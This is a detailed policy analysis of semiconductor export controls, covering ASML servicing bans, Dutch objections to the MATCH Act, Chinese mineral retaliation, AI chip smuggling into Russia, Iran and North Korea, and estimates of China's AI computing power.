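Chinese factories had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines by early 2026, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). About 270 were the NXT:1980i, the model that can make 7-nanometre logic. Some of the 343 may no longer be in use, or may never have been installed.

IO+ reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%. Huxiu credits the same figures to Bank of America and says they cover new immersion machines as well as servicing. That broader scope is more plausible, because servicing in China brings ASML only an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 3% of its expected 2026 revenue.

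A 14% to 15% loss on revenue of €44 billion would be €6.2 billion to €6.6 billion, nearly three-quarters of what ASML might earn in China this year. The actual loss could be smaller while demand for chipmaking machines is high, because ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere.

The effect on China would depend mostly on servicing. IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that other technicians would soon take over the repairs. In his view, the resulting Chinese maintenance industry would remain even if Washington later changed its policy, and ASML would permanently lose its influence over the machines. He may be right about the long run, but even a year or two of lower yields would matter to a government trying to slow China down, especially while Huawei's stock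 of foreign dies and memory is running out.

### The Dutch objections and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government objects mainly to the act's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that America is not the boss of Veldhoven, where ASML is based. Huxiu notes that the Netherlands has accepted controls on EUV and newer DUV machines for years, so the dispute is largely over who decides on export controls.

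Sjoerdsma also complained of a double standard, because the United States was asking allies to restrict machines while still exporting very powerful AI chips to China. This criticism was fair for most of 2026. It is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and it would be weaker still if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

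The act's sponsors answer that the current rules are unfair to American companies because they are stricter than those their foreign competitors face. Senator Pete Ricketts said that the current arrangement "puts American companies last". The sponsors also say that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around rules aimed at particular factories. They respond to concerns about sovereignty by saying that the act puts diplomacy first. This is only partly true, because the June text let an ally choose its own legal method but required its controls to have "the same practical effect" as the American ones, which would leave little of substance to negotiate.

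The Netherlands planned to work with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the act out of the defence bill. Germany has a stake because Zeiss makes ASML's optics. If this effort failed, the Netherlands would ask the US government not to enforce the law and would look for European countermeasures. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, backed the Dutch position, saying that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

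The first plan seems to be failing. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, but the defence bill that House leaders released on 8 December included it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. It quoted McGuire as saying that the final version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can now buy. The Senate and the president must also approve the bill.

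### Persuasion, shared rules, compensation and compulsion

Washington has mostly relied on persuasion, which worked for EUV machines in 2019 and, after months of delay, for newer DUV machines in 2023. Persuasion has limits even with a willing partner. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in June 2026 but was still opposing the MATCH Act in November.

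Shared rules are easier for companies to follow and make it harder for one ally to take another's sales, but they take the longest to write. Under a rule of unanimity, the most reluctant member determines how fast the group moves, and in the Wassenaar Arrangement an adversary, Russia, can veto new controls. A smaller group of countries that make chipmaking tools would avoid Russia's veto, but the Dutch could still hold out.

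The US has hardly tried compensating allies for lost Chinese sales. If ASML keeps about 35% of its revenue as operating income, a 16% to 17% loss would be around €2.5 billion a year. The US government could afford that, but paying a foreign monopoly would be hard to defend in Congress. Tariff relief or a larger share of American chip subsidies for Dutch suppliers might be easier to defend. The June text called only for officials to assess what "additional incentives" allies might need, and offered no money.

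The United States also compensates allies by exempting them from some of its rules. In December 2024 BIS spared Japan and the Netherlands from its new rule on foreign-made tools because they had controls of their own. A similar exemption let South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories without separate licences. BIS replaced that standing permission with yearly approvals at the end of 2025. This gives Washington something to bargain with every year, but it also makes South Korea less sure that cooperation will be rewarded.

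The quickest way for the United States to force compliance is through American parts and technology, which ASML needs to build its machines. This has two serious drawbacks. Allies will resent it, as Europe did during the pipeline dispute of 1982, and ASML might have to break Chinese rules to obey American ones. IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it drops a contract to obey another country's sanctions.

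In its early years, CoCom combined a threat with aid. The MATCH Act includes a threat but no aid, so the Dutch will probably comply but give little help. This is a problem because American officials need Dutch inspectors to check where machines and spare parts go.

### China's own chokepoints

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It produces about 98% of the world's new gallium, around 60% of its germanium and about 90% of its refined rare earths. Gallium goes into radio and power chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

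China has usually announced new mineral controls soon after a Western restriction:

| Date | Western action | China's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 June: the Netherlands publishes its first DUV controls | 3 July: export licences for gallium and germanium |
| 2023 | 17 October: BIS tightens its chip rules | 20 October: export licences for graphite |
| 2024 | 2 December: BIS restricts HBM and more tools | 3 December: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
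| 2025 | 2 April: the United States announces new tariffs | 4 April: export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| 2025 | 29 September: BIS extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | 9 October: much wider rare-earth rules |

Five Chinese steps within ten days of a Western one are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the timing doesn't prove that every Chinese step was a response, and China must have prepared some of them in advance.

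China's export rules of October 2025 copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The American threshold is 25% for most destinations. China also said it would review exports case by case if the rare earths were for making chips at the 14-nanometre node or below, so it could have delayed supplies to TSMC, Samsung or ASML whenever it wanted.

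China has also acted against individual companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker. It opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024. In October 2025 it blacklisted TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die inside a Huawei chip.

### How the Nexperia dispute hurt a third party

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from future restrictions. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have included Nexperia.

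The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia the next day, citing fears that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its products. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

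These chips cost a few cents each and have nothing to do with AI. China still used them to pressure a European government, because factories can't finish a car without them. Dutch ministers have good reason to expect similar treatment if they align with the MATCH Act, and Washington couldn't protect them from it.

### How the pressure changed American decisions

Chinese pressure helped reverse at least three American controls in 2025. Washington lifted its ban on chip-design software in exchange for rare earths. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow H20 sales was also tied to rare-earth magnets. After China announced its October rules, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to a truce under which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States did the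 same with its Entity List rule on subsidiaries. China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April.

All three American controls were less than four months old. Washington kept its older controls on HBM and EUV machines, even though Beijing asked for relief on HBM. In December 2025 it did loosen an older rule by allowing H200 sales, but partly out of concern about Huawei's growth. New controls are probably easier to trade away because companies haven't yet adapted to them and few officials have a stake in them.

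Washington tightened chip controls in 2026 despite the truce. BIS issued its remote access rule the week Trump was due to visit China, and officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Beijing threatened countermeasures but kept its 2024 mineral ban on hold, and may be saving stronger measures for the MATCH Act. In July, it had already denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

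A law would also make the control more credible and harder to trade for minerals, because a president can't repeal an act of Congress during a summit. BIS, by contrast, can cancel a restriction by letter, as it did with design software.

### How quickly each side could find substitutes

The times below are rough judgements, and they assume that governments keep paying for the work.

| Who depends on whom | Possible substitute | Time for a large reduction |
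|---|---|---|
| West on China for gallium | Extraction at alumina refineries, for example in Australia | 1 to 3 years |
| West on China for germanium | Zinc refineries and recycling; Korea Zinc plans a plant for 2028 | 2 to 4 years |
| West on China for rare-earth magnets | New mines, refineries and magnet factories | 5 to 10 years |
| China on the West for HBM | CXMT | 2 to 4 years |
| China on the West for immersion DUV machines | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and others | After 2030 |

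Japan's experience is the best guide for rare earths. China restricted shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then invested in the Australian miner Lynas, found ways to use less and built up stocks. It took about a decade to reduce its dependence on China from about 90% to a still high 60% or so. Some of the heavier rare earths are harder to replace because almost all the refineries are in China.

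Gallium is much easier to stockpile because American manufacturers use only about 20 tonnes of the metal a year. At $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year stockpile would cost $40 million, less than the price of one immersion DUV machine. The stockpile wouldn't cover the gallium in imported wafers and components, so allies would need stocks too.

The West could therefore end its dependence on Chinese minerals with money, permits and time, while China has to solve very hard engineering problems to replace ASML. But the West's weakness is more urgent, because a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, whereas a ban on new lithography machines takes years to have its full effect. Governments that plan to tighten controls on these machines would be wise to fill their mineral stockpiles first and share them with the allies most likely to face retaliation.

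## Applying the controls to Russia, Iran and North Korea

China can respond to chip controls by making more of its own chips. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no factory that can make advanced AI chips, so they have to get them all from abroad. How hard that is depends mostly on what they want the chips for. A guided missile needs a few small chips, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of large ones working together.

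### What Russia lost in 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia designed some of its own chips, and TSMC made some of the best ones, according to an article reposted by Climateer Investing (2025). After the invasion, the United States banned sales of semiconductors to Russia, including some made abroad with American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan soon imposed bans too. Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying Russia almost immediately, as RFE/RL (2025) reported.

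Russia hasn't found a domestic replacement for foreign GPUs. In October 2026, a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in the systems that run critical infrastructure because Russia had no GPUs of its own, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

### Chips for weapons

From the start, ordinary chips reached Russia despite the ban. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said shortages had forced Russia to take chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators. But the economist Maxim Mironov found in Russian customs data that semiconductor imports almost doubled in 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US made dual use microchips continue to be imported to Russia*. If he measured imports by value rather than quantity, higher prices may explain part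 of the increase.

Most of these chips came through China. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) describes customs data on 2,358 large shipments of American-brand chips to Russia in 2022, worth over $740 million. Hong Kong and mainland China accounted for $570 million of that. In six months of 2023, Russia imported over $502 million of Western chips, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Verstka* (2023).

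Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, searched customs records and found that more than 300 companies had sold at least $108 million of Nvidia products to Russian buyers since the invasion, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists. Most sold to Russia only once in these records, so a seller may have already stopped selling there by the time officials blacklist it.

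Some of this hardware ended up in weapons. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, in a Russian S-71M cruise missile, and dated it to March 2025. They found others in two types of drone. By Nvidia's specifications, even the strongest Jetson Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, below BIS's limits for AI chips. The broader ban on semiconductors still covers it, but Nvidia says it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, and vetting every buyer would be hard.

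Customs records have also become less reliable. They show Russian imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it bought over 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than in 2023. Importers may have stopped declaring processors as such.

### The AI computing power Russia is known to have

Russian companies have publicly listed six large AI machines, all from before the invasion. The figures for Yandex, Russia's main search company, come from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) and *Galushkin* (2021). TOP500's *SberCloud* covers the state-owned bank Sber, and TOP500 also lists the telecoms company MTS's machine. TOP500 lists processor cores instead of chips, so the last three chip counts come from dividing the core counts by the number of cores in each Nvidia server.

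| Machine | Owner | Year | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,592 A100s | 500 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2021 | 1,096 A100s | 350 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 A100s | 340 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | About 790 A100s | 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | About 1,200 V100s | 150 |
| GROM | MTS | 2021 | About 160 A100s | 50 |
| Total | | | | About 1,640 |

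The largest known shipment since then is several times bigger than all six machines combined. Over five months in 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers, and records list 998 of them as containing H100s. TechSpot doesn't give the number of chips per server, but the order cost about $300 million, or $270,000 per server, which is about the price of a server with eight H100s. At eight per server, the shipment would have included almost 8,000 H100s. Indian trade rules allowed the exports.

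The price suggests that Russian buyers weren't paying a large premium in 2024, unless a middleman added one after the declared sale. The shipment also means Yle's $108 million must be far too low as a total for Nvidia chips. Yle probably missed chips that crossed the border inside other companies' servers.

Other chips are harder to count. A person with inside knowledge of Sber told RFE/RL that the bank had acquired around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, but outsiders can't verify that number, and some of the GPUs may have come from the Indian shipment. HSE University's *HPC Cluster "cHARISMa"* lists H100s and H200s in the Moscow university's 51-server cluster. Nvidia didn't start shipping H200s until 2024, so these must have reached Russia despite the ban.

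If Sber's 9,000 GPUs were all H100s and none came through India, Russia's publicly known total would be about 19,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1% of what China had at the end of 2025, and far less than Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 for the chips smuggled into China. Russia's actual total could be higher, because this figure leaves out any shipments that journalists missed.

### Weapons and frontier training compared

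Russia aims to produce 130,000 large drones a year, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. If every one carried a Jetson module, at an assumed price of $500, Russia would need to import $65 million worth a year. The smaller modules are about the size of a bank card, and hundreds of companies have already brought Nvidia products into the country.

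A cluster of 100,000 H100s, by contrast, would need 12,500 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $3.4 billion at the price of the Indian shipment. It would also need about 140 megawatts of power, more than 100 times what Yandex's three supercomputers use, and a steady supply of spare parts. A smuggler could get some of the hardware through, but someone would probably notice an order that large or the building that housed the cluster.

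The difference in training time is just as large. These are the times needed to train Grok 4 if every chip ran at its full rated speed:

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six listed Russian machines | 1,640 | 4.9 years |
| With the Indian shipment | 9,600 | 10 months |
| With Sber's reported GPUs too | 19,000 | 5 months |
| Large frontier cluster | 100,000 | 1 month |

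The real training times would be two or three times longer, and the Russian rows assume that rival companies pool all their chips. Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and the leading developers have since moved on to bigger training runs.

Russia could train a weaker but still useful model much more easily than a frontier model. If the chips from India worked together perfectly, they alone would take about two weeks to do the computing that DeepSeek needed for V3. The barrier has therefore probably kept Russia from training frontier models, but not from training good ones.

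Large clusters are also easier to attack. Yandex moved its three supercomputers to new sites after drone attacks on its data centres in October 2026, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex said the machines were undamaged. It had to move 472 servers, and a frontier cluster of 12,500 servers would be much harder to hide or relocate.

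### How much of Russia's lag the controls explain

Imports of AI servers seem to have fallen sharply since the Indian shipment. The Russian company Kodik says that unofficial imports of GPU servers dropped from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery times rose from two months to six (CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026)). If Kodik is right, the barrier is working much better than it did two years ago. But these figures come from one company, and newer servers are so much more powerful that fifty of them with eight B300s each would have almost as much computing power as all six of Russia's pre-war machines.

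Russia caused some of the shortage itself. An industry ministry order restricting component imports led to shortages of memory and other equipment, and by October 2026 officials were urgently considering exemptions, according to CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026).

The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts more weight on Russia's institutions. He argues that weak property rights and courts keep the country from turning its technical talent into successful companies, and that sanctions, the war and emigration have made this worse. As evidence, he points to the successful ones Russians have built abroad, such as the data-centre company Nebius.

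Russia's institutions probably explain why it has no company like OpenAI, but they explain the change after 2021 less well. They were much the same in November 2021, when Russian companies owned four of the 50 fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list. By June 2025, Sber's faster machine had dropped from 43rd to 125th, and the bank hadn't listed a newer one. Listing is voluntary, though, and a company with smuggled chips has good reason not to report them.

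Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argues instead that sanctions "bring self-reliance", citing Russia's own language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. This is partly true of software, but the listed supercomputers of the companies behind both models run on Nvidia chips, and the working group's proposal to allow foreign GPUs suggests that Russia is still a long way from making its own.

### Iran and North Korea

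Iran and North Korea also depend on imported AI chips, and the American embargoes on them are older and broader than the controls on Russia. Since 2017, a UN Security Council resolution has banned exports of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, which covers servers and chips. The resolution formally binds China and Russia too. The UN has no such ban on exports to Russia, which can veto one.

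These embargoes haven't kept ordinary chips out of weapons either. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapon parts, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. About three-quarters came from US-based companies. One of the Russian drones with a Jetson Orin was a version of Iran's Shahed.

A frontier cluster would be an even bigger project for Iran and North Korea than for Russia. Iran's Simorgh supercomputer, unveiled in 2021, had a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 21.5 for Yandex's Chervonenkis. Simorgh's speed is little guide to what Iran has bought since. Kiselev writes that Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, with local versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the companies. If so, Iran may now have fewer private buyers for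 AI chips. In North Korea, a cluster drawing 140 megawatts would use roughly a twentieth of the electricity the country is thought to generate.

A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek's V3, so even one smuggled server could run the model for a team of hackers or weapons engineers. Trade statistics and satellite images could not rule out such a server in Tehran or Pyongyang. Outsiders also lost one of their best sources on North Korea in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated sanctions violations.

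### Chips, rented computing and models from abroad

Russia's obvious alternative to Nvidia is China. On 21 May 2026, Chinese media reported that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, intended to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Russia wants Chinese GPUs* (2026). Gref went to China that month to discuss getting the most advanced ones, but a person with knowledge of the talks called them inconclusive (AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026)). In August the Russian company Rubytech announced that it had tested Russian language models on Chinese GPUs (CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026)). The public evidence is too thin to judge how many Chinese chips Russia has received.

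China's own shortage makes large exports unlikely, but it wouldn't prevent small ones. One per cent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be 8,800, more than five times the total for Russia's six listed machines. Beijing could spare that many if it wanted to please Moscow. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 11% of Huawei's output while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are waiting for chips. The controls that hold back Huawei's production therefore also help limit Russia, but this effect will weaken as Chinese output grows.

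Russian companies could also rent chips abroad. After Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres in 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets companies use foreign ones if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is a natural choice, since many Russian companies already operate there. In October, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the full order would provide about 9,100 H100-equivalents.

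BIS's November 2026 limit on renting to companies from D:5 countries also applies to Russian customers. Freedom could let them use about 200 B300s, or 25 of its 300 servers, before it needed a licence under that rule. Those chips have nearly half the computing power of Russia's six listed machines combined. BIS set the limit with China in mind, and it is loose for a country with so few chips. Other sanctions still make many such deals illegal or risky. Freedom's owner, Timur Turlov, also gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with the country. Sber and Yandex haven't said whether they will move any work abroad.

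Export controls on chips are least effective at restricting models that anyone can download. According to CSIS, Russia mostly adapts American, French and Chinese models, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use rather than trying to build large models from scratch. Russia therefore gets much of the benefit of other countries' training clusters without owning one.

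Russia still needs chips to run those models for large numbers of people. CSIS reports that Russia is aiming for one exaflop of computing power (a million trillion operations a second) by 2030. That would take about 500 H100s if the target counts 8-bit operations, or about 15,000 if it counts 64-bit operations, as TOP500 does. Miller, in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*, writes that Russia has smuggled thousands of chips for AI-enabled drones and yet "remains a bit player in AI". It would still be one if it had the equivalent of 15,000 H100s in 2030.

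## Measuring whether the controls work

Russia has so few AI chips that a list of known machines and shipments gives a fair idea of its position. China has millions, from legal sales, smuggling and its own factories, and its companies rent more abroad. Nobody publishes a complete count, so anyone judging the controls has to combine several measures with different weaknesses:

| Measure | Recent figure for China | Main weakness |
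|---|---|---|
| Yearly chip output | Huawei: under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | Leaves out imported, smuggled and rented chips |
| Total computing power | About 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 2.8 million with rented chips | Depends on guesses about smuggling and renting |
| Largest data centre | About 7% of the world's largest | Leaves out chips spread over smaller sites or held abroad |
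| Prices and shortages | Unofficial Nvidia servers cost three times as much as a year earlier | AI chips are scarce outside China too |
| Lag of Chinese models | Six to nine months | Depends on much more than chips |

All five describe China as it is. Judging the controls also requires an estimate of what China would have had without them.

### Yearly chip output

Epoch AI gets its total for Huawei in 2026 by multiplying the numbers of Ascend 950s and 910Cs by what each chip is worth in H100s:

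1.07 million × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.8 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's figure is 3.8% of the 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

Counting chips alone would overstate Huawei's growth. Huawei will make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but the 950 is weaker than the 910C. If the 2025 mix matched Patel and colleagues' forecast, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes will be only about 1.6 times the 2025 level.

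Huawei's share also depends on how chips are converted into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used total processing performance here, which counts the very fast 4-bit mode of Nvidia's B300 and rates the chip at about 3.5 H100s. ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which rates a B300 at only about 2.5. Counting every Nvidia chip at 2.5, which is too low for the newer Rubin, would cut Nvidia's total to 15 million and raise Huawei's share to 6%.

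McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, starts from different chip counts. In his central case, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs, and Nvidia makes 6.75 million. His high case doubles Huawei's output. He also says three million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's computing power, which implies an Nvidia total of about 33 million H100-equivalents.

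The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects much lower Chinese production. Its estimate of how much licensed H200s could add implies that China will produce only 200,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese output (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |
| McGuire, central case | About 650,000 | About 33 million | About 2% |
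| McGuire, high case | About 1.3 million | About 33 million | About 4% |
| IFP | About 200,000 to 250,000 | | |

McGuire's ratios are close to Epoch AI's because he assumed more computing power for Nvidia, and in the high case for Huawei as well. IFP's figure is probably low because of its assumptions about memory. In Epoch AI's estimate, chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and the other chips use foreign HBM or the slower memory of the 950PR. Leaving out most of those other chips gives a total much nearer to IFP's.

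A single licensing decision can matter more than these disagreements. President Trump declined to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip, to China. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) put its computing power at more than 12 times that of the H20, or about 1.8 times that of the H100. Half a million B30As would therefore match the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

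### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei isn't China's only AI chip designer. ChinaTalk counted the chips that each had sold by early 2026:

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

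The smaller designers made almost half the chips but supplied less than a quarter of the computing power. If their share of computing power stayed the same in 2026, they would add about 260,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000.

A fair comparison would also include Nvidia's American rivals. McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 chips had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Adding the smaller Chinese designers to Huawei's total and Google to Nvidia's leaves the ratio almost unchanged, at about 3.7%. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone were worth more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

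These forecasts could be too low if memory became plentiful. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Twenty million dies would make ten million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. That would be a very large improvement for China but only 22% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

### How much computing power China has

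ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, from four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

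Without the rented chips, the total falls from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 million chips inside China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk separately estimates that Chinese models need computing power equal to 2.8 million chips, which fits with Chinese companies renting about a million.

Official Chinese figures provide a rough check. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it counts 8-bit ones. The comment doesn't specify the precision, and officials may have left out smuggled chips.

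More than half of ChinaTalk's total came from smuggling and renting. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the share slightly lower, at almost half. If BIS's November 2026 rule ended all the renting, which it probably won't, Chinese companies would lose over a third of their computing power. An official who looked only at Huawei's output would not see that loss.

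Epoch AI has also used customs records to trace where chips went. Taiwan's exports are a good starting point because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. 蕃新聞 reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power.

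On those figures, the United States has about seven times as much as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Counting rented chips as Chinese would lower it to about five to one. All these ratios are valid, but they suit different purposes. A government worried about what China could use in a war should probably leave out chips that a provider in Malaysia or Japan can switch off, while one worried about the next Chinese model should include them.

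### The Horinger data centre

The largest data centre matters because a developer trains a frontier model most easily on chips at one site. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building. One of the campus's three zones had so few that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips.
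2. They worked out how much heat the remaining units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. Four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of equipment.
3. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blurred blades of moving fans. Three seemed to be in use.
4. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

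This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none close to Colossus 2.

Horinger also shows why announced electrical capacity is a poor guide to computing power. China's Envision Group opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. A caption in Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls the campus the world's largest single AI computing facility. Horinger's chips use about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At Horinger's efficiency, 2 gigawatts would support about 950,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus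 2 already has. Filling the campus would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Those chips would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. They would also be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for them.

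### What China would have without the controls

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China still took that share of Nvidia's output, it would receive 4.6 million to 5.8 million of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026.

China's real supply for 2026 is much smaller:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers, at their earlier ratio to Huawei | 260,000 |
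| Licensed H200s | Up to 120,000 |
| Smuggled chips, if the flow matched Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | 480,000 |
| Total | About 1.7 million |

Without the controls, China would therefore have received roughly three times as much new computing power, even if it had made no chips of its own. The three million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 could narrow the gap. Each card must have a TPP below 4,800 to be legal without a licence, so together they provide at most as much computing power as 900,000 H100s. If Nvidia delivered them all this year, the ratio would fall to about two.

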